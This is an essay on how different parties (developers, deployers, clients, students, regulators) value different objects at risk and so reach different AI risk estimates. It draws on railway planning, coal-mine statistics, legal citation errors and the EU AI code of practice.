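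People at the same AI company can disagree sharply about which risks matter most. De Miguel Velazquez (2025), in *Beyond Templates*, recalls teaching AI ethics at a prominent AI organisation where some staff worried most about artificial general intelligence and competition with China, while others argued for focusing on more immediate problems such as bias and over-reliance. This is an anecdote from a research proposal, so it can't establish how common such disputes are. But if colleagues with similar jobs name such different risks, their role can't fully explain what they see as the risk.

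Another method is scenario writing, which *Anticipating Impacts (2023)* used to explore how generative AI might affect the news. News consumers, content creators and technology developers read about the technology, wrote a story about its effects, and then considered whether a legal duty to disclose the use of AI would change what happened in the story. Stories can include details that a rating scale leaves out, such as who gets hurt and how.

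However, the instructions also specified whether the main character should be a news consumer, a content creator or a technology developer. That alone could produce differences between roles. People asked to write about a developer will probably include product launches and angry customers, whatever their own job. To separate the effect of the writer's role from that of the character's, researchers could have developers write about consumers and consumers write about developers. If the developers' stories still resembled one another, the writer's role would be a better explanation than the character's.

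### Separating the role from the person

In the studies so far, experts believe that AI exposes some parties to more harm than others, and academic AI experts see less risk than the public does. None of these studies shows that a party's role causes it to identify a particular risk, and people with similar roles disagree a good deal where they can be compared.

Differences in knowledge could also explain why roles rate risks differently. Suppose people who understand how a model works rate a risk at 3 and everyone else rates it at 4, whatever their role. If 80% of developers and 40% of end-users understand the model, developers will average 3.2 and end-users 3.6. A survey would show a gap between the roles even though role had no effect of its own.

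It isn't clear whether knowing more about AI makes people see it as more or less risky. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people familiar with AI trusted it more, but also a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier. Knowledge may also be part of a party's role. A developer knows what went into its training data because it is the developer, so researchers who removed every effect of knowledge from their results would also remove some of the effect of role.

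Self-selection may matter even more. Experts who choose a career in AI research probably expect good things from AI, while those who choose to work on AI risk probably don't. The academics in Brauner's survey were less worried than the public, whereas the specialists in the Delphi study thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The two studies asked different questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned.

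Country and politics also make it harder to isolate the effect of role. More than three-quarters of the Delphi panellists who gave a region were from North America or Europe, and the news study shows how much emphasis can vary between countries and between outlets in one country. If most developers in a survey live in California and most end-users in India, the researchers could easily mistake a difference between places for a difference between roles.

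The interviews with German bankers and officials come closer to showing whether a party's role predicts what it sees as the risk. The interviewees spoke for themselves and connected their fears to their work. One supervisor, for example, worried about banks slipping through the rules. But von Scheve and Lange were not trying to measure whether bankers differed more from officials than from one another.

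Following people who change jobs would be a better test. Researchers could ask an engineer at an AI company to describe, in her own words, what could go wrong with a model and what that would damage, then ask again a year after she moved to a hospital that uses the same model. Her politics and country would probably be the same, and she would still know how the model works. If her worry had shifted from the company's reputation to patients, her new position would be a likely reason. The researchers would need to start asking before she decided to leave, to rule out that she moved because her worries had already changed.

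## How the choice of object at risk changes the estimate

If an engineer leaves an AI company for a hospital and starts to worry about patients instead of her old employer's reputation, her estimate of a model's risk will probably change, even if the model fails as often as before. A person can estimate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, but what she wants to protect affects which event she counts, what unit she divides by, how she measures severity, and how far she follows the consequences.

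### The railway planners' scores

The Swedish railway planners near Trollhättan scored each risk's probability and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, so a risk could score between 1 and 25. By May 2007 their list had shrunk from 125 risks to 86.

Boholm and Corvellec recorded how the planners arrived at some of the scores, which multiply probability by consequence. The planners gave poor planning and lack of competence a 4 for probability and a 5 for consequence, for a total of 20. They gave loss of trust in the Rail Administration a 3 and a 4, for a total of 12. The discovery of a new species, or of unknown archaeological remains, scored 5. The planners gave it a 1 for probability because they thought such a find unlikely, although they admitted that some of the bogland had not been investigated very well. They gave it a 5 for consequence, the highest score, because of the delay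 it could cause.

A conservationist would disagree with the planners about which event is the risk. For her, discovering a rare species is good news, because the law can start to protect it. She fears that builders will destroy the species, perhaps without knowing it was there. She might give that a 2 for probability, because of the bogland, and a 5 for consequence, because the species might live nowhere else. Her score would be 10, twice the planners' score. These numbers are made up, but because she and the planners are assessing different events, a more thorough survey would move their scores in opposite directions. It would raise the planners' score by making a discovery more likely, and lower hers by making accidental destruction less likely.

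The planners did consider nature, and discussed a landslide that could cause an ecological disaster in a local river. They also had a reason of their own to survey early, since one of them asked whether a late find would make the agency look careless. But they scored the discovery as a threat to the project.

The scores also depend on how finely people divide up events. The planners discussed merging some risks and splitting others. If they had split a 40% chance of a landslide into ten places with a 4% chance each, every entry would have looked minor, though the overall risk would have been the same. A score of 4 also doesn't have to mean twice the probability of a 2, so a total of 20 isn't necessarily four times as bad as a total of 5. The project leader said that "risk estimates are very subjective".

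### Which false citations count

Companies that sell legal research tools have had to decide what to count as a hallucination. LexisNexis advertised that its assistant, Lexis+ AI, gave linked legal citations that were "100% hallucination-free". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that assistant and two from a competitor, Thomson Reuters, on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. By that definition, the tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers.

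LexisNexis's claim could be true only if it meant that the links led to real documents. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. Whether this answer counts as a hallucination depends on whether the term covers false statements or only invented cases.

A lawyer who wants to protect her client's case needs the wider count, because she can also lose by citing a real case that doesn't support her argument. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. A law firm that mainly fears headlines about made-up cases might care more about the narrow count. Neither count shows how often today's tools fail, because the tests date from 2024. About a tenth of the test questions also contained a false premise, and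 that share may differ in lawyers' own questions.

Counts of court cases differ as well. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares three American totals from early June 2026. The researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded 1,058 cases with reported improper use of AI in a court filing. Lexis had put a warning about suspect citations on 889 decisions, and Westlaw on 797. Part of the gap may come from which state courts each covers. All three totals leave out false citations that nobody caught, or that a court noticed but didn't report. A judge can start from any of the totals to estimate how much court time these citations take up, but a client who wants to know how often people lose cases because of them needs to know about the uncaught ones too.

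### Deaths per ton and deaths per miner

The same deaths can also give different risk estimates depending on what they are divided by. Slovic's *The Psychology of risk* gives an example from Crouch and Wilson. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much less risky as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but "marginally riskier" as measured by deaths per employee.

This can be checked against official figures. *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, from the American mine safety agency (MSHA), lists the number of miners and deaths for each year. *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*, from the government's energy statistics agency (EIA), gives output as 560.4 million short tons in 1950 and 612.7 million in 1970.

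| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |

The two rates are related:

deaths per ton = deaths per miner × miners per ton

Producing a million tons in a year took about 862 miners in 1950 and about 236 in 1970. This drop was large enough that deaths per ton fell even though each remaining miner was more likely to die. Laird explains in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health* that new technology let the mines keep up production with far fewer people. Hundreds of thousands of miners lost their jobs, a loss not included in either deaths per ton or deaths per miner.

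Slovic's example is right that deaths per ton of coal fell and deaths per miner rose between the years he compares, though a 35% rise is more than marginal. But the rise depends on his choice of years, because mining deaths vary a lot from year to year. Pooling the five years around each date gives rates of 1.54 deaths per thousand miners for 1948–52 and 1.55 for 1968–72. It is safer to conclude that far fewer miners died per ton of coal, while a miner's chance of dying in an accident hardly changed.

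Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton more appropriate from a national point of view, since the country needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per employee more relevant to a labour leader. Laird objected that this makes concern for the miners look like a special interest and concern for total deaths look like the public interest. Crouch and Wilson also thought a good analyst should present both rates and let the decision-maker choose. That would help, but Laird pointed out that the method doesn't ensure that the analyst will think of every relevant unit.

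AI developers have a similar choice between errors per statement and errors per answer. Suppose a model gets 2% of its statements wrong, independently of one another. The chance that an answer with n statements contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

The chance that an answer contains at least one error is about 10% for five statements and 26% for fifteen. A developer could therefore improve its score per answer just by making answers shorter. Someone who wants a single fact from a long answer might care more about errors per statement, but a lawyer who pastes the whole answer into a brief needs all of it to be right.

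### How bad it is, and for whom

Measuring severity requires choosing a scale, even when the only harm is death. One accident might kill a 30-year-old who would have lived another 50 years, while another kills two 75-year-olds who would each have lived another 12. The second is twice as bad by number of deaths, but the first is about twice as bad by years of life lost. Slovic lists both measures and argues that choosing either involves a value judgement.

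The railway planners had trouble judging how severe it would be if the line's different technologies failed to work together. Someone said that the consequences would not be very big, but could be very high if the failure happened on the day of the inauguration. The fault and the repair might be the same as on any other day, but the planners would also have the agency's reputation to protect in front of guests and reporters.

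An estimate also depends on where the analyst stops following the consequences. In one of Slovic's examples, someone put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and seven people died. The damage to the product's image then cost its maker, Johnson & Johnson, more than a billion dollars. An analyst who wanted to protect customers could stop at the deaths, while one working for the company would have to continue to the lost sales, so each estimate would leave out much of the harm that concerned the other analyst.

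False citations can have a long chain of consequences too. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment against a company because its lawyer had repeatedly filed unchecked AI-generated citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, says the client could presumably sue the lawyer for malpractice. A court administrator might trace the consequences only as far as the hours the judge spent on the filings, while the client would trace them to the lost case and the lawyer's insurer would trace them to the malpractice claim.

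In 2023 the judge in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prominent case involving fake opinions generated by AI, described whom such opinions can harm. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that they can waste the opposing party's time and money, take up the court's time, deprive the client of arguments based on real precedents, and damage the reputations of judges falsely named as authors. An estimate that covers only the client leaves out the harm to the opposing party, the court and those judges.

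### An invented legal assistant

The following case is invented, including all its numbers. A developer trains a language model, and a deployer uses it to build a legal assistant that gives 1,000,000 answers a year. One percent of the answers contain a false citation. Users miss 10% of these, and 5% of the ones they miss end up in court:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50 filings a year

Each filing costs a different client $20,000. The deployer refunds each client $2,000 and faces a 2% chance of losing a $5 million contract. The developer faces a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million in sales. The courts lose time, which has no agreed price.

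| Party | What it wants to protect | Calculation | Expected loss per year | If users miss 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Their money | 50 × $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Deployer | Its revenue | 50 × $2,000 + 2% × $5 million | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Developer | Its sales | 0.1% × $50 million | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Courts | Their time | 50 filings | No price | No price, but 100 filings |

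The clients' estimate is twenty times the developer's, although all the parties agree on how often the assistant fails and nobody has made a mistake. The developer counts the sales it loses when failures affect its clients, but not the clients' own losses. The clients have no reason to count the developer's lost sales.

Counting answers instead of clients can make the gap look even wider. If the assistant serves 10,000 clients a year, the developer can truthfully say that only one answer in 20,000 leads to a bad filing, even though one client in 200 is harmed. A client who hears only the first figure might think her risk is a hundred times smaller than it is.

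The courts' row has no dollar figure, so anyone who adds up the dollars will in effect count the harm to courts as zero. But judges do consider invented citations a burden. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports their complaints that these citations distract from the merits of cases.

### If users miss twice as many errors

Suppose the deployer opens the assistant to people who represent themselves in court, and the share of false citations that users miss rises from 10% to 20%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) gives reasons to expect such an increase. People without lawyers may bury or omit important facts when describing their problem, which makes errors more likely, and they are the least able to notice an error in the answer. According to UNC Law Library, about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's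 database involved people representing themselves. That doesn't establish that they miss a larger share of errors than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many people in each group used AI without being caught.

If twice as many errors were missed, there would be 100 filings a year. If, for simplicity, we count the people without lawyers as clients who lose the same $20,000, the clients' expected loss doubles to $2 million. The deployer's expected loss rises by half, because it pays twice as much in refunds but still has a 2% chance of losing the contract. The developer's estimate doesn't change. Its test results don't change either, since the model still puts a false citation in 1% of its answers. A developer that watched only its sales forecast and its error rate would therefore miss the increase in the clients' and deployer's losses.

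This result assumes that the chances of losing the contract and of losing the sales stay fixed. If doubling the number of bad filings also doubled both chances, the deployer's estimate would rise to $400,000 and the developer's to $100,000, so every party's estimate would double. The developer therefore has a financial reason to care about the extra filings only if its customers hear about them and some leave.

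### Why the losses don't simply add up

Adding the three original amounts in dollars gives $1,250,000, which is too high. The clients' $1,000,000 is their loss before refunds, and the deployer's $200,000 includes the $100,000 it pays them. The refunds are a transfer: they move part of the loss from the clients to the deployer without creating a new one. To avoid counting the $100,000 twice, one can subtract it from the clients' losses:

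$900,000 + $200,000 + $50,000 = $1,150,000

The refunds are still a cost to the deployer, so they belong in its estimate. They cause an error only when someone adds the parties' losses together.

Courts can also transfer costs from one party to another. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. His payment shifted the cost of their work to him, so a total that included both would count the same money twice.

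Even the corrected total may be too high. If the deployer loses its $5 million contract, a competitor will probably get most of that business. If a client loses a valid claim for $20,000, her opponent keeps money that he should have paid her. An economist who looks only at total wealth might count neither as a loss, apart from the cost of the dispute. The client, and anyone who thinks people should get what they are legally owed, would still have good reason to count hers. Whether to include a transfer in the total is partly a value judgment, but counting one payment as two losses is an error.

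### Different values and wrong numbers

A deployer accused of underestimating a risk could sometimes fairly reply that its estimate concerns a different object at risk. In the invented case, the deployer's $200,000 estimate of its own potential losses is correct. It would be misleading only if the deployer presented it as the total harm.

But suppose the deployer believed that users miss only 1% of false citations, when they actually miss 10%. It would expect 5 filings a year instead of 50, and would estimate its loss at $110,000 instead of $200,000. That estimate would be wrong even if the deployer cared only about its own money. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, one can keep the object at risk fixed and ask whether better evidence would change the number. If it would, the parties disagree at least partly about facts.

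Corvellec suggested starting a risk assessment by asking what managers value and why. The answers could explain why the developer's estimate is so much lower than the clients', but only a test of users could show whether they miss 1% or 10% of the errors.

Under the relational theory, people can still be wrong about whether the required causal link exists and how often it leads to harm. When the railway planners discussed a tunnel collapse, they set the probability at 2 and nobody objected. Agreement in a meeting is weak evidence for such a number, and records of earlier tunnels would have been a better guide, whatever the participants valued.

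Companies' claims about legal assistants can involve both kinds of disagreement. The dispute over LexisNexis's use of "hallucination-free" is partly about which event to count. But Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025, which would break the promise even on its narrowest reading. Thomson Reuters said that its checks made sure answers were "grounded in good law", but in one answer its Westlaw assistant described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. That answer is not grounded in good law, whichever object at risk is chosen.

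Values can also affect which factual mistakes people discover. In the invented case, the developer's estimate doesn't include the share of errors that users miss, so the developer could be wrong about that share by a factor of ten without noticing anything odd in its own figures. It might truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem. Laird recommends answering such statements by asking whether there is any evidence that the risk is absent. The clients have the most to lose if the share is high, but they don't have the records to measure it.

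## Estimating risk when the parties value different things

A regulator deciding whether a company may release an AI model needs one answer, even if the company, its customers and the people affected have each calculated a different risk. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the Berkeley report with the hallucination example, Raman and colleagues think the subjectivity of the parties' views "should be central" to risk estimation. But they also want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed one.

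The thresholds mark intolerable risk, the level at which a developer should not build or release a model without reducing the risk. If one evaluator counts deaths and another counts lost jobs, they may disagree about whether a model has reached that level even though neither has made a mistake.

One way to satisfy both demands is to address them one after the other. The parties first decide which objects at risk count and write them down. Evaluators then estimate how likely each object is to be damaged, and how badly. The parties' values determine the list, and the evaluators then all answer the same questions about it.

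### A trial run with an exam monitor

Golpayegani and colleagues used a hypothetical tool called Proctify to test AIRO, the core of their vocabulary of AI risks. Proctify watches students through a webcam during online exams. It alerts an instructor if a student looks away from the screen or leaves the room, or if someone else appears. The university presumably wants to protect the value of its degrees. An honest student might stare at the ceiling while she thinks. She wants to protect her reputation, and perhaps the privacy of her bedroom.

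For the method to work, the university only has to accept that her bedroom belongs on the list, whether or not it cares about the bedroom. If it refuses, someone with authority over both sides has to decide before the method can proceed.

Suppose the parties record honest students' reputations as an object at risk, and agree that the tool may flag at most 2% of honest students. In a trial with 1,000 honest students, it flags 15. Two evaluators with the recordings should both report 1.5%, even if one considers cheating a scandal and the other hardly minds it.

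The parties could still disagree about whether Proctify passes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9% to 2.5%, so the true rate may be above the limit. Raman and colleagues discuss the same problem for tests of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. An evaluator can compare the limit with the average result, in which case Proctify passes, or with the upper end of the interval, in which case it fails. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger sample when the interval includes the limit, but the parties also need to agree beforehand on which number to use.

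Severity is harder to agree on than frequency. *AI Harmonics*, by Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), cites research on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI did harm. The database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings, partly because they had incomplete information. Two evaluators who agree that Proctify flagged 15 honest students may still disagree whether that is "moderate" or "severe". The parties can avoid some of this disagreement by recording a unit, such as students flagged or exams cancelled, and setting the limit in that unit.

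The list will also need revising, because people's priorities are often less stable than they admit, as Boholm and Corvellec warn. A student might not think of her bedroom as something to protect until she has spent three hours there in front of an examiner's camera.

### The Berkeley researchers' advice

Raman and colleagues recommend basing estimates on risk scenarios, which trace how a model's capabilities and circumstances could lead to a particular harm. They cite the FDA, the American medical regulator, which considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt a patient, and how many patients are exposed. Since nobody can list every AI scenario, they advise starting with a limited number. Regulators would then draw up a fuller list with academics, companies, civil society and the communities affected, and rank the scenarios by likelihood and impact.

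Raman and colleagues divide the work among several parties. They want developers to estimate the risk of single catastrophic events rather than pass that job down to deployers. Researchers and civil society evaluate the severity of slower harms to society, such as widespread discrimination. Regulators decide how much harm is acceptable, and developers have to keep their models below that level.

Raman and colleagues don't trust companies to set the thresholds alone, because tolerance for risk differs between institutions and countries. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one. They cite a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds, though this doesn't establish that third parties would set them well.

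This division mostly fits the idea of settling values before estimating, but developers who choose how to measure harm could still make an important value judgement while appearing only to calculate. Raman and colleagues note that people might tolerate different levels of risk if they measured effects on quality of life instead of lives lost. A model that only made millions of jobs more miserable would score zero on deaths. The choice of measure largely determines the object at risk, so regulators should choose the measure before developers start their estimates.

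The report also recommends a margin of safety, so that developers stop well before a model could cause severe harm. If they plan to publish its weights, they might set the limit halfway to the level of a human expert. For some risks, they shouldn't count the model's safeguards, because users can get around them. A margin protects against errors in the estimate only for the harms it covers, so a very cautious limit on deaths doesn't protect privacy.

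Some of the report's thresholds fail its test of agreement. A model crosses the threshold for weapons of mass destruction if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific papers. Raman and colleagues define "substantial" as more than detectable, so two evaluators with identical results could easily disagree. Elsewhere they give example sentences with "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers. However, they were writing a template for regulators and developers to complete, and asked for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

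### Four methods and their objects at risk

Touzet and colleagues propose modelling the risks of advanced AI by combining scenarios with estimates of likelihood and harm. Developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits on what society will tolerate. Touzet and colleagues leave those limits to policymakers and democratic debate. But when developers choose the scenarios, they also initially decide which harms to estimate. If they omit wrongful accusations, a regulator could set a good limit on such accusations but have no estimate to compare with it.

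An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that many assessments of AI start with a model's capability and ask what harm it could lead to, when they should start with a harm and look for everything that contributes to it. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion because the levee had broken. The essay also attributes the nearly 1,400 deaths to weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure, which an engineer who started with the levee could easily miss. Risk modelling can avoid this mistake. Fault tree analysis, one of the techniques that Touzet and colleagues adapt, starts with a bad outcome and works back to its causes.

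*AI Harmonics* starts with harms that have already happened, using incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, where people have labelled each case by type of harm. Vei and colleagues only rank severity, so a "severe" case counts as worse than a "moderate" one, but by no specified amount. For each type of harm, they calculate one index, related to the Gini coefficient that economists use to measure inequality, to show how severity is concentrated. Political and physical harms scored highest, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these need the most urgent attention.

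They criticise companies' internal assessments for neglecting the people who suffer the harm, and want affected users and communities to help judge severity. However, their index groups cases by type of harm. Ten cases of financial harm might consist of five minor losses to investors and five severe losses to people on benefits. If the two groups swapped places, the severity ranks would be the same, and so would the index.

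Vei and colleagues also test whether their rankings are robust to "annotation noise", meaning inconsistent labels. Some inconsistency is noise, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong box. But if a student and an examiner rate the same false alarm differently because they value different things, averaging their ratings removes the disagreement that the relational theory is meant to explain.

AIRO keeps more of this information. It has entries for likelihood and severity, and it separates consequences from impacts and AI subjects from the parties that use or supply a system. An accompanying vocabulary lists 17 types of AI subject. A record for Proctify could therefore name students as the people affected and the university as the deployer. The person filling in the record still decides which harms to enter, with help from lists based on the AI Act and international standards. AIRO's definition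 of risk also doesn't include who made the judgement, so a student reading the record might not know whether "low severity" was the university's opinion or her classmates'.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to models that can perform many kinds of task. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces, covers only models with "systemic risk", and its drafters had about 5 to 15 companies in mind. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to comply with legal duties that the EU began enforcing on 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these duties cover risks linked to cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and fundamental rights. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for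 information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The law thus settles some of the objects at risk, but companies have wide freedom to decide how much damage to accept. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, with tiers of risk and criteria for which tiers are acceptable. The framework has to state whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead, and apparently a company may state that they don't. The code's opening principles call for taking account of people likely to be affected and for involving "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but not for a separate estimate for each group.

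The code does avoid adding different kinds of harm together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers are supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is acceptable. A very low risk of cyberattack therefore can't make up for a high risk of manipulation.

| Method | Who chooses the harms | Does it record exposed groups separately? | Does it produce one score? |
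|---|---|---|---|
| Risk modelling | Developers, through their scenarios, with outside audits | It assigns them no separate role | No, it estimates likelihood and harm for scenarios |
| AI Harmonics | People who report and label public incidents | They may help rate severity, but the index is by type of harm | One index for each type of harm |
| AIRO | Whoever fills in the record, guided by the AI Act and standards | Yes, as AI subjects | No |
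| EU code of practice | Legislators and providers | The principles call for involving them, without separate estimates | No, each systemic risk must be acceptable |

None of these methods is enough on its own, so a regulator could reasonably combine them. It could use AIRO's entries to record who is exposed to what, public incidents to find harms that developers have missed, and risk models to estimate harms that haven't happened yet.

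### No common unit

Even with a complete record, someone may have to choose between objects at risk that have no common measure. Boholm and Corvellec cite researchers in economic sociology who found no agreed exchange rate between, for instance, environmental and economic value, but who also observed that people who value things differently still manage to trade them.

Separate limits, like those in the code, remove some of the need for an exchange rate, because evaluators can reject any option that breaks one. But several options may remain. Suppose 2,100 students take an exam and 100 of them cheat. On a lenient setting, Proctify catches 70 cheats and flags 10 honest students. On a strict setting, it catches 90 and flags 40. Both settings respect the 2% limit. Moving to the strict one catches 20 more cheats and flags 30 more honest students:

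30 / 20 = 1.5

A university that chooses the strict setting is therefore accepting 1.5 extra false alarms for each extra cheat it catches, even if no one on its staff has thought of it that way. The university still has to choose a setting, but recording the two objects separately lets students see this rate, which a single "accuracy" score would have hidden, and object to it.

There is still a good case for one shared severity scale. A government with limited money has to compare very different threats. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which puts pandemics and cyberattacks on the same chart of likelihood and impact. A shared scale also stops each company from inventing a lenient one. Raman and colleagues favour standard scales where possible, with bands such as 0–10 and 11–100 deaths.

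The designers of such a scale have to set exchange rates between kinds of harm, though. If they define level three as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, they treat one death as equivalent to $10 million. Wide bands also hide some improvements, since a safeguard that cuts the expected toll from 90 deaths to 20 leaves the risk in the same band. And a scale can leave out an object at risk, as the experts in the Delphi study found when they had to rate harm to AI systems.

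The best compromise is probably a shared scale with a separate column for each kind of harm, and a published explanation of why its designers put a given number of deaths on the same level as a given dollar amount. Governments could then compare risks, and anyone who disagreed with one of these equivalences could recalculate the comparison.

### Self-serving descriptions and missing people

When asked what it wants to protect, each party may answer in its own interest. When the Swedish railway planners discussed who would pay for weather emergencies, someone remarked that contractors "might speculate in weather". If the railway pays for exceptional rain, a contractor gains by calling an ordinary wet month exceptional. Similarly, an AI company could describe a problem as misuse by customers when it could equally well be described as weak safeguards.

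CSET considers it critical that providers define their risk tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance as a release approaches. Signatories of the code may update their frameworks, but they must log what they changed and why. These rules can reveal that a company has moved its limit, but not that the limit was too lenient from the start, which is a reason for regulators to set it.

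A company can also distort its assessment without meaning to. The Knight essay cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who found that routines designed for efficiency can filter out the information about risk that regulators want. It also cites Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who argue that companies generally represent only their economic stakeholders. Other scholars reply that only companies have the expertise and money to do the work. According to the essay, their expertise is necessary but not sufficient, and it recommends giving outsiders a part in strategic decisions about which risks to reduce and how.

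The people most exposed to a risk may have nobody to speak for them. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department, analyses the code's rules on who manages risk. Providers have to allocate four responsibilities among their own people: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Those people could do their jobs perfectly and still never hear from a student wrongly flagged by an exam-monitoring tool built on their model.

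The AI Act's Advisory Forum includes some outside views. In November 2026 its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, to represent non-commercial ones (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A digital rights campaigner may understand the flagged student's problem very well, but the student didn't choose her and can't replace her. Raman and colleagues add that affected groups need to learn about known harms before anyone consults them, since people can't say much about a risk they have never heard of.

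Records of public incidents are a partial substitute for a representative, because an injured person can appear in them without attending a meeting. But AIAAIC's database contains incidents that the media covered, so someone who lost a job interview because of a faulty score and never found out will be missing from both the meeting and the database.

### Urgent risks

Collecting these views takes time, and a developer could prolong the consultation to postpone a limit it dislikes. For some risks, the consultation isn't worth the delay. Nearly everyone wants to avoid a deadly epidemic, so a regulator can limit a model's help with biological weapons before deciding how to weigh privacy against convenience.

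The parties may also hold fewer distinct views than it seems. *Controversy over antibacterial silver* analysed texts from the media, government, campaigners and companies in the Swedish dispute over silver. Their arguments were based on four main values: the environment, health, sewage treatment and whether the products worked. Existing assessment methods already covered many of the concerns. A list of four values is short enough to use, though a dispute about AI models with thousands of applications would probably need a longer one.

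Raman and colleagues also repeat a useful rule from earlier work on thresholds, that the limit should be stricter when an assessment covers fewer kinds of harm. A regulator could set a strict provisional limit at once and relax it as the developer assesses more of what people want to protect. The developer would then have a reason to finish the consultation quickly. The rule won't help if the missing harm is unrelated to the limit. For example, a stricter cap on cyberattacks doesn't protect a student's reputation.

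### Talking to someone who sees a different risk

All of this requires the parties to talk to one another. Boholm and Corvellec presented their 2011 theory partly as a new approach to risk communication, and they later wrote a chapter on what it can teach risk communicators. In their view, communicating about a risk depends on understanding how the other side sees it. In Aspen, for instance, officials needed to know that residents doubted the causal link.

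Officials don't necessarily work this way. For *Svenska myndigheters kommunikation om risk*, Boholm interviewed staff at six Swedish government agencies about how they communicate risk. The staff agreed on little about its purpose, but thought it crucial to pass reliable expert knowledge down to the public. Passing down knowledge does little for people who already know the facts and want to protect something the experts left out.

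Boholm and Corvellec would have people who manage risks ask themselves what they value, why they value it, and where that esteem comes from. They also found that drawing up a shared list of risks brings people together, even if each person reads the list differently. The university and its students could start with such a list. If students mainly fear an accusation on their records, the university could promise that no alert goes on file until a person has watched the recording and heard the student's explanation. That would take little effort, and the university might never have thought of it while defending the software's accuracy.

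*Improving risk communication and public participation through mutual understanding* similarly argues that better mutual understanding can address conflict and mistrust over the expansion of Germany's high-voltage grid. But some conflicts would remain even if each side understood the other perfectly. The university might use Proctify because it can't afford exam halls, while a student doesn't want a camera in her bedroom on any terms. Understanding can even help the stronger side get its way, as when a university that knows what students fear advertises an appeals process and then rejects every appeal.

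Openness may also make relations worse before it makes them better. In *The battle for hearts and minds?*, Gouldson, Lidskog and Wester-Herber (2007) studied companies that tried to engage openly with the public about environmental risks. Where people had already lost trust in a company, managers reported that relations could deteriorate at first. Gouldson and colleagues argue that trust can then recover and grow, a pattern they call a "j-curve". The evidence for the early decline is managers' impressions, and the later improvement is more of a prediction. Still, a university that judged its new openness after a month might well give up too soon.

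The student with the camera in her bedroom has less reason to wait. If the university can ignore what it learns from her, a right to take the exam in a hall would help her more than another conversation.
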